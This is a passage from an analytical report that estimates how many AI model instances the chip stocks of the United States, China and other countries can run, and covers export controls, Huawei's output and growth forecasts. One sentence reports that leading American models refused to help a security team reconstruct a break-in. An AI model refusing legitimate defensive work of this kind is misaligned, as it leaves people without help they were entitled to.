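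Forecasters who use the method reply that long contracts tie up much of the rented supply, that rival developers would bid for the rest, and that a government might allow a sensitive model to run only on secure machines. These points are reasonable for the first few months after a breakthrough, but the method still doesn't work for measuring a country, because the number of chips a country has available for inference bears no fixed relation to any one training run.

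### Counting memory traffic instead of operations

To write a token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters and the instance's cache from memory. The cache is a record of the text the instance has handled so far. Fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic, and a method that counts only operations leaves out this time.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the case of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. One reading serves every user whose request is in the same batch. Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The rack then reads the parameters 1,000 times, which takes 0.87 seconds, and spends another half a millisecond per user on the caches. The arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user.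 Because the rack can do both jobs at once, the slower one sets the pace:

time per batch in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × users) and (1.5 × users)

Going from 100 users to 870 lengthens a batch from 0.92 to 1.3 seconds but raises the rack's output from 109,000 to 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond 870 users, the speed of the arithmetic limits output, so adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

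Real racks run slower than these speeds. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. Allowing for those losses and assuming a common technique for generating several tokens at a time, it estimated that the rack would produce 400,000 tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip.

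Longer requests cut this drastically, because every instance's cache grows with the text it handles. Epoch AI's estimates for the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 were:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Instances per chip at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 118 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 35 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 3 |

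The same chip can therefore run over a hundred short conversations or three agents that are deep into a large programming project.

Dean used memory traffic to estimate how many AI researchers a leading company could run in 2027, on a specialised chip that he expected such a company to design. The chip would hold 17.8 terabytes and read 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would take up 5 terabytes, with about 11 for caches. Dean put 440 instances on each chip. Writing one token for each instance means reading all 16 terabytes, so each instance writes 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 instances.

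This method requires a guess at the size of the caches instead of a utilisation rate for arithmetic. Dean's 440 instances leave 25 gigabytes for each cache. Without compression, the dimensions he assumed would require at least 250 gigabytes, and the chip could hold only 44 instances. But heavy compression is normal. Kimi K2.6, for example, needs less than 0.3 gigabytes for 8,500 tokens.

### Which factor moves the answer most

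The estimates above give a range for each factor:

| Factor | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips (H100-equivalents) | 0.8–1.4 million | 1.8 |
| Share used for inference | 30–60% | 2 |
| Utilisation | 5–30% | 6 |
| Operations per token, GPT-5 | 100–600 billion | 6 |
| Tokens per human working day | 240,000–8 million | 33 |
| Tokens written per second by all GB200 and GB300 chips, longest to shortest requests | 500 million–20 billion | 40 |

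The last row partly overlaps with utilisation, since long requests are one reason that chips run below their top speed. Even so, the length of the text each instance handles has the largest effect on the number of instances. The largest uncertainty in converting instances to workers is how many tokens a day's work takes. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an essay on electricity demand, also describes tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured. Better information about chips, the factor that gets the most attention, would narrow the range of estimates very little.

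The choice of model can matter as much as any of these. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 will allow, since memory supply limits chip production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, or 11 to 58 times as many. These counts don't show how far extra copies can make up for a weaker model.

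Those totals also assume every chip runs agents. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assumed only 20 per cent of the computing would serve paying customers. At that share, the frontier count falls to between 7 and 34 million.

Prices can be used to check the chip-based methods. Casey Milkweed calculated that an hour of expert work costs about $6 in model fees, roughly the price of renting an H100 from Amazon for half an hour. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people. That assumes a rental price of about $12 an hour. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used to calculate its training costs, $6 buys three hours, and the same chips would do the work of only 1.3 million people. However, model fees include the developer's profit, so the computing costs less than $6, which would raise both estimates.

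Two estimates can agree by coincidence. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that the whole world's chips could support 6.8 million workers, almost exactly the number Epoch AI gives for one company. The paper assumes a world stock of 6 million chips comparable to the H100, while Epoch AI's database lists more than 15 million, and it defines a worker as 100 tokens a second. With 15 million chips, its method would give 17 million workers.

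### Why an instance is not a fixed unit

The operator of a stock of chips can run fewer instances to make each one faster. Dean's thousand chips could run 440,000 instances at 45 tokens a second each. If the operator instead spread each copy of the parameters over ten chips and served only ten instances from each copy, the chips would run 1,000 instances at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each instance would be 30 times as fast, but there would be only 1/440 as many, and total output would fall from 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

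Which arrangement is better depends on the work. Checking a million files for security flaws splits into a million separate jobs, so the slow copies would finish sooner. Debugging one program is a chain of steps that each depend on the last, so the fast copies would finish in a thirtieth of the time. Someone who counts instances would rate the slow copies 440 times as powerful as the fast ones, whatever the task.

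An instance also takes longer over each step as it works and its cache grows. Agents that operate ordinary desktop software need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person, according to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, and their later steps can take three times as long as the early ones. While an agent waits for a web page to load or a program to finish, the chip can serve someone else, but the agent's cache still takes up memory unless the operator moves it elsewhere. Eight-hour sessions can therefore differ greatly in how much computing they use.

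Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session and compare agents with employees by hours worked. An agent runs 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40, so their 33 to 171 million agents work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million employees. The conversion is simple and easy to check, but it counts fast and slow agents equally. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

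A count of instances therefore has to specify the model, the speed at which each instance writes, and the length of the requests. For example, two analysts could check each other's work if the estimate were three million instances of Kimi K2.6, each writing 50 tokens a second and reading 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Without those details, an estimate of three million AI agents could describe chip stocks that differ a hundredfold.

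Comparisons between countries are much less uncertain than the counts themselves. If two countries run the same model on the same kind of work, the operations per token and the tokens per working day cancel out. A country with nine times as many chips then runs nine times as many instances, provided that both countries use the same share of their chips for inference, reach the same utilisation and have chips with similar memory. Inference share and utilisation are partly matters of choice. If the smaller country used 60 per cent of its chips for inference while the larger used 30, and ran them at twice the utilisation, the ratio of instances would fall from 9:1 to just over 2:1. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* predicts that economic pressure will push utilisation up wherever chips fall short of demand. That pressure should be strongest in the country with fewer chips.

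## How much computing capacity does each country have?

At the end of 2026, the United States has roughly six to eleven times as much AI computing capacity as China. The ratio depends on which chips an analyst counts and whether the analyst rates them by processing speed or by memory. Pilz and Khan give the fullest comparison in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress. They project that the top five American developers will end the year with an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, while China's top developers will average 130,000. That is about 10 to 1, with an 80 per cent interval from 6 to 18. Their other counts give different ratios:

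| Count | Chips included | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chips | All AI chips inside each country, whoever uses them | 11 to 1 |
| Top developers, by processing speed | Chips available to each country's leading developers | 10 to 1 |
| Accessible chips | Chips each country's firms can use anywhere, including by renting | 8.1 to 1 |
| Top developers, by memory bandwidth | Chips available to the leading developers, rated by how fast they read memory | 6.2 to 1 |

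The hosted and accessible counts differ mainly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance* describes how ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, reportedly got access to advanced Nvidia chips through a Malaysian cloud company. Those chips count toward Malaysia's hosted capacity and China's accessible capacity.

If the American total is about the same whether computing is counted by location or by the firms that can use it, Chinese firms can use 36 per cent more computing than China hosts, so about a quarter of what they can use is abroad. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, puts the share at up to a quarter.

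By late November, the US government had changed its export rules to stop this renting. If the change works completely, China's accessible capacity will shrink to what it hosts, and the American lead in accessible capacity will rise to about 11 to 1. The rule already seems to be having some effect, as rents for B300 chips fell while Asian data centres looked for American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). Losing those chips would cut China's computing by a quarter, while gaining them would add only about 3 per cent to America's.

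### Processing speed and memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, matters most while a model writes its answer. Schreiber, of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that processing speed determines how fast the model reads the prompt.

Two chips with the same processing speed can run a model at different speeds if their memory differs. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, but the Institute for Progress notes that it runs models better because it has six stacks of newer memory, while the H100 has five of an older type. The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, has only about a sixth of the H100's processing speed but reads memory about a fifth faster. It would take about six times as long as an H100 to read a long contract but would write the summary slightly faster.

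The leading American developers' advantage over the leading Chinese ones falls from 10 to 1 in processing speed to 6.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth, probably in part because Chinese companies bought many H20s while American rules allowed it. These ratios imply that the Chinese developers have about 1.7 times as much memory bandwidth per unit of processing speed as the American ones.

The processing ratio better indicates how much training each side can do, while the memory ratio better indicates how many instances each can run, especially agents that work for hours on long files. Neither ratio covers the links between chips, which *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) includes in its model of running costs.

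### Checking the totals against the world's stock

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The total sold had tripled during the year, so buyers must have added about 13 million. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, buyers would add about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total sold to 53 million, with about 42 million running if installation takes three months.

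Pilz and Khan's five American developers would together have 6.85 million B300-equivalents. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s by Epoch AI's figures and about four by the Institute for Progress's. The five would therefore have 17 million to 27 million H100-equivalents, or 40 to 65 per cent of all the chips running in the world.

Epoch AI estimated their share at less than half at the end of 2025 and expected it to rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding faster than the industry. Pilz and Khan's figures are therefore plausible, though the higher conversion rate would require very fast growth.

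Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Applied to 42 million running H100-equivalents, those shares give the United States about 30 million and China about 4.2 million, a ratio of about 7 to 1, the same as Dan Wang's.

Timing may explain part of the difference from Pilz and Khan's 11 to 1 ratio, since Epoch AI's shares cover everything shipped since 2022 and theirs is a projection for the end of 2026. Counting in B300-equivalents probably also gives more weight to the newest chips, few of which reach China. If 11 to 1 is right, China hosts about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

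The Chinese total is much less certain than the American one because so many of China's chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. If only the smuggling estimate changes, China's total ranges from 1.6 to 2.9 million, and the American lead from about 9 to 1 down to about 5 to 1.

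Some widely used figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts the world's chips by owner, and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that its Chinese category includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but no smuggled ones. That category therefore omits about a third of China's full capacity. Data on individual sites are also incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

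Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia was running about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 older chips. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Only two other reviewed sites in China are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By the estimates above, that site has between a quarter and two-fifths as much computing capacity as all of China.

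The Horinger estimate also fits Pilz and Khan's average for Chinese developers. That average, 130,000 B300-equivalents, is at least 325,000 H100-equivalents, or about four times the Horinger estimate. A leading Chinese developer must therefore spread its work over several sites or rent chips abroad.

### A rough count of instances

These totals can give a rough number of instances for each country, using the formula from the previous section. Suppose both countries use 40 per cent of their chips for inference and keep those chips busy half the time. Suppose too that every instance runs Kimi K2.6 and writes 50 tokens a second, and that every H100-equivalent performs as well as its share of one of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which count as about 2.5 each. If an instance reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, one H100-equivalent can run about 14 instances. The United States could then run:

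30 million × 0.4 × 0.5 × 14 = 84 million instances

The same calculation gives China 8 to 12 million. Changing the length of the requests changes both numbers:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 280 million | 25–40 million |
| 25,000 | 84 million | 8–12 million |
| 128,000 | 7 million | 0.6–1 million |

The counts are probably too high for both countries, because older chips run large models less efficiently than a GB200. They may also understate China's position relative to the United States. The chips of China's leading developers seem to have 1.7 times as much memory bandwidth per unit of processing speed. If that is true of the whole Chinese stock, and if memory limits the work, China could run 13 to 20 million instances at the middle length, and the American lead would be four to six to one.

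### Who can use a national total?

No American organisation controls 30 million H100-equivalents. The five best-supplied developers had about 6 million between them at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which stressed that these estimates were tentative:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | Guess at its share of Google's chips |
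| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo and known sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 million | Guess at its share of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Known sites |

Companies use the rest for many other purposes. Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and sells access to Google's models. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram and Facebook. Smaller developers, biologists and makers of video tools also need chips. A government could in principle redirect this computing to a national project, but would have to take it from paying customers.

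Capacity can also move between companies quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was nearly half the capacity xAI had been using a few months earlier. The deal changed the standing of two leading developers but not total US capacity.

If China pooled its computing and the United States did not, the way each country divides its chips could matter more than the totals. Parrack raises this possibility as an objection to his own argument for pacing. Before the new export rule, Chinese firms could use roughly 3.7 to 5.7 million H100-equivalents at home and abroad, while the top five American developers average 3.4 to 5.5 million each. A Chinese government that put every chip its companies can reach into one project would therefore have about as much computing as the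 average top-five American developer, but it would have to shut down nearly every other AI service in China.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls it lazy to assume, as many analysts do, that a lot of China's data centres stand empty, which would make the country's real capacity even smaller. It counts more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. The American total is only 2.3 times the Chinese one, but both include data centres of every kind, including those that store files and run websites.

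A provincial data centre with few tenants adds to China's total in gigawatts, but it adds nothing to the total in H100-equivalents if nobody has installed AI chips there. The evidence on chips points to a shortage. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded what it could make. Moonshot also had to turn away new subscribers in the summer. Some older or badly connected chips may well sit unused, but a large discount for idle chips seems unjustified.

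A country's chips can run another country's models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market, because most people who use ChatGPT or Claude go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

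In a count of instances, these copies belong to whoever controls the chips. If an American cloud company runs a million instances of Kimi, the United States can redirect them or shut them down, but Moonshot can't. China may still gain customers and influence from its models' popularity, but it can't put those instances to work.

### Countries that host chips without controlling them

About 18 per cent of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. That share would amount to more than 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, nearly twice what China has. But a country can host a data centre without owning the chips in it, or own the chips without deciding what they run. The United States mostly owns and controls the chips it hosts, while countries in the Gulf and Europe often do not.

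Stargate UAE, a project announced in May 2025, would place computing capacity in the United Arab Emirates, but much of that capacity would be American if counted by who has access to it. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate with Nvidia's chips. G42 would earn money from the computing, but OpenAI would choose which models to run, and the project would depend on the American government's permission to export the chips.

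The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommended expanding US computing capacity abroad, partly to draw undecided countries closer to the United States. The host country still has some power over such projects, since it supplies the land and electricity and could close the site in a dispute.

Chips abroad also face physical risks. After war broke out with Iran, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. An American total that includes chips in the Gulf is therefore a little less secure than one that counts only domestic chips.

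Europe has its own supercomputers and a few model developers, but American companies run much of its cloud computing. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, a little over half of China's. How much of that Europe could use in a dispute with the United States depends on who operates the machines and which models run on them.

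Access to a model can disappear suddenly. According to Cain's *China has subverted the AI race* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and an American export-control order suspended access to it until 1 July. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes the policy as a restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A European bank that had built its software around Fable 5 would have lost access until 1 July, whatever chips nearby data centres had.

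A country with its own chips could switch to an open-weight model, and the best of those are Chinese. It could run as many instances as before if the replacement needed no more computing, but the replacement would be several months behind the model it had been using. Cain describes how Hugging Face, a New York company that distributes AI models, made this switch for a different reason. Its security team asked leading American models to help reconstruct a break-in, and when they refused, the team downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines.

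Countries that rent their computing from American cloud companies are more exposed to American export controls, which now cover some remote cloud services as well as chips and models. A single order could therefore take away both the model and the computing needed to run a replacement.

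## How fast will capacity grow, and could the balance shift?

Chipmakers sold most of the world's AI computing power within the past two years, so a country's future share of that power depends mainly on its share of new chips. The world's stock is likely to keep growing fast until at least the end of 2027. Whether China's share grows depends on Huawei's output, American export rules and how quickly each country can connect new data centres to the grid.

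### From a silicon wafer to a running data centre

A chip factory prints circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts the wafer into dies. The most advanced circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which come almost entirely from the Dutch company ASML. A packaging plant then joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold a model's parameters and feed them to the processor. The finished chips go into servers in a building with cooling and a large electricity supply. The slowest stage limits how fast capacity can grow, because a die can't run a model without memory, and a finished chip can't run one until it is installed and powered.

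When Dean made his forecast for *AI 2027* in April 2025, he estimated each stage separately. AI chips had used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's most advanced wafer production in 2023, so he thought wafers were very unlikely to run short before 2028. Packaging and HBM were tighter. He expected manufacturers to double their output of both each year, then cut that rate by a factor of 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. That left growth of about 1.65 times a year in the total area of AI chips. Designers also get about 1.35 times as much processing out of the same area each year, so:

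growth in computing power = 1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2 times a year

For 2026, he expected factories to make AI chips with a total area equal to that of 16 million H100s. Each H100-sized area would do 1.64 times as much work as an H100, for a total of about 26 million H100-equivalents.

Other forecasters start from electricity. They add up the power supply of existing and announced data centres and divide by the power each H100-equivalent needs. At Dean's figure for 2026, 0.7 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site would hold 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This conversion is unreliable. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about the continent's future in AI, puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, while Dean had expected 15 gigawatts for a similar number of chips. Some of the difference may come from half-empty sites or older chips, but the conversion alone can clearly make a forecast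 wrong by a factor of two. Forecasts based on announcements also count some data centres that are never finished and miss others that companies build without announcing.

### Testing a forecast from 2025

Dean projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

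The latest count is Epoch AI's 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* still used that figure in May 2026. Epoch AI's January figure of over 15 million probably covers sales only up to September. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, sales in the last quarter would have been about 4.4 million, which accounts for most of the difference.

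Dean's 18 million was therefore about 10 per cent below the number of chips sold, but too high if he meant chips in use, which probably numbered 12 to 16 million. It was a good forecast either way, though he overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth, and these errors partly offset each other. He started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply fewer than 7 million, and he expected the stock to roughly double during 2025, when it tripled.

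The error in the growth rate matters more for the rest of the forecast. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will have sold about 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. About 107 million of those would be running if installation takes three months, and 85 million if it takes six. If annual sales only doubled, the total sold would still reach about 100 million. Dean's forecast for 2027 now looks about right for chips in use and too low for chips sold.

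### Forecasts to 2031

Growth will probably slow after 2027. By then AI chips will take up a large part of TSMC's advanced production, and Dean expected wafer supply to cut growth in chip output from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. *Europe 2031* forecasts that growth in total capacity will fall from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. Capacity would then be about 370 gigawatts, 12 times the level at the start of 2026. As a check, *Europe 2031* estimates that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031, which could in theory make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. Using half of that output for AI would supply 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast needs.

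In the same forecast, China's share of world capacity rises from about 11 per cent now to 15 per cent by 2031. The United States has a little under 70 per cent that year, Europe about 5 and everyone else about 11. These are shares of electrical capacity, and Chinese chips do less work per watt. *Europe 2031* puts China's present share at only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. Both estimates of China's present share probably leave out smuggled chips, since they seem to come from Epoch AI's data on chip owners.

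These shares imply that China gets about 40 per cent as much processing power from each gigawatt as the rest of the world does. If that continued, 15 per cent of the world's electrical capacity in 2031 would give China about 7 per cent of the world's processing power. The American lead would then be under 5 to 1 in gigawatts but about 11 to 1 in H100-equivalents. China's share of electrical capacity could therefore rise while the American lead in computing barely changed.

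### Why the speed of a power connection matters

An American share of nearly 70 per cent would be about 255 gigawatts in 2031, almost a fifth of the total generating capacity Dean expected the United States to have in 2027. Electricity could therefore limit American growth even if chips were plentiful.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, uses a financial model to compare data centres in different countries. It finds that how soon a site gets power matters most. A one-year delay in getting power would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less. Moderate tariffs on servers would cost about a third as much as the delay, and losing the usual state tax breaks about 60 per cent as much.

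At $70 a megawatt-hour, running a 100-megawatt site all year costs about $61 million in electricity. If that price doubled, the extra cost would take roughly eight years to equal the cost of a one-year wait.

Local opposition can also slow American growth by holding up permits and power lines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are all becoming tighter constraints in the United States. They rank the country near the top of places to build, along with the United Arab Emirates, because big American projects move fast. A one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

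Such delays would probably reduce computing capacity in the United States more than the capacity its companies can use. An American developer that can't get power in Virginia can rent a data centre in Finland. As *Europe 2031* points out, chip factories are already working close to their limit, so moving data centres changes where the chips go but not how many there are. Delays would help China directly only if the chips could go there.

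### Can Huawei close the gap?

China has plenty of electricity, so it can run inefficient chips. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues against selling China better chips, but he accepts that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, research talent and data. Huawei says it plans to make up for weaker chips by producing many more of them.

McGuire tested that strategy by comparing the two companies' published plans and estimates of their output. His high case for Huawei assumed twice as many chips as the highest public estimate for 2025:

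| Year | Huawei chips, middle case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.4 million | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

In the high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, yet its share of computing power falls by more than half. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and according to the published plans, they will be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

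Export controls on manufacturing equipment explain much of this. SMIC, the company that makes most of Huawei's chips, can't buy EUV machines and relies on a process that Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90 per cent of TSMC's on the same kind of process. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it couldn't get enough of this memory.

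Huawei's software is a further handicap. Blablová and Rahman describe it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best chip, performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. This makes Huawei's chips more useful for running instances than for building better models. The 910C also lags slightly less in memory bandwidth than in processing power, with 40 per cent of the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 and about a third of its processing power.

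Evidence from 2026 has mostly supported the sceptics. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still trails the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents this year, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's output for the year would roughly equal what one leading Chinese developer already has.

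These forecasts could prove too pessimistic. Most come from supporters of export controls, and outsiders know little about SMIC's factories. The Institute for Progress itself cites a forecast that SMIC's production of Huawei dies would grow 2.75-fold during 2026. But the gap is so wide that such errors would matter little before 2028. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made 100 times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

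### The H20 and the choice of measure

China can also import chips, and the American government has had trouble deciding which ones are harmless. Its earlier limits focused on processing power, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory and stay within them. The chip is slow at training models but good at running them.

In spring 2025, the Institute for Progress warned that three Chinese firms were about to receive more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, more than doubling China's stock of the chip. The size of that order depends on what one counts:

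| Measure | 1.3 million H20s equal |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.3 million H100s |
| Processing power | About 220,000 H100s |
| Memory bandwidth | About 1.6 million H100s |

Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, was then the largest in the world, with the processing power of about 275,000 H100s. The order had less processing power than Colossus but about five times the memory bandwidth.

An official who believes the number of instances matters most would see the H20 sale as a major transfer of power, while one who believes the best model decides the contest could approve it with little worry, because the chips would do little to train a better model. The H20s would still have improved Chinese models somewhat, since developers also use inference to generate training data.

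The US government required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, which froze orders. Nvidia announced in July that it could resume sales, but Chinese regulators then banned imports. The Institute for Progress thought the regulators wanted to promote domestic chips, while McGuire thought the ban was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips.

### What H200 sales could change

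The better chip was the H200, which has about 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, put the decision into effect on 15 January. Unlike the rules the H20 was designed to meet, it caps both processing power and memory bandwidth. A chip qualifies if it has less than about 1.3 times the H100's processing power and less than about twice its memory bandwidth.

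Capping the performance of each chip doesn't cap a buyer's total computing power, because the buyer can connect more chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 per cent more money. For many kinds of inference, the H200 costs about the same to use as newer chips. The total number sold therefore matters most. BIS capped sales of each product to China at half the number sold for use in the United States.

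The institute estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China would. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. To see how such ratios would affect the total stock, suppose that American capacity grows from 30 million to 75 million H100-equivalents during 2027 and that China starts the year with 4.2 million:

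| American gain for each unit China gains | China's stock at the end of 2027 | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 49 (no exports or smuggling) | 5.1 million | 15 to 1 |
| 21 (no exports or smuggling) | 6.3 million | 12 to 1 |
| 6.7 (unlimited H200 sales) | 10.9 million | 7 to 1 |
| 1.2 (unlimited H200 sales) | 41.7 million | 1.8 to 1 |

One year of unlimited chip sales to China could almost erase an American lead that Huawei has little chance of closing this decade. But the scenario in the last row would require Chinese companies to spend nearly as much on chips as American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. McGuire replies that Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get the chips.

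Sales to China might also leave fewer chips for American buyers. HBM and packaging are scarce, and the Institute for Progress notes that H200s and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use much of the same supply. To address this, BIS requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders.

Actual sales were far below these scenarios. The US government approved sales to about 10 Chinese firms, but *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that its export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the quantity shipped was "trivial". Beijing was also holding back purchases. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside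 the mainland. If all 10 firms had received that many, China would have gained a million H100-equivalents, at least a quarter of the computing capacity it hosts.

Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The first two rows of the table now look most likely, though smuggling will make the real lead smaller.

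### Export rules in December 2026

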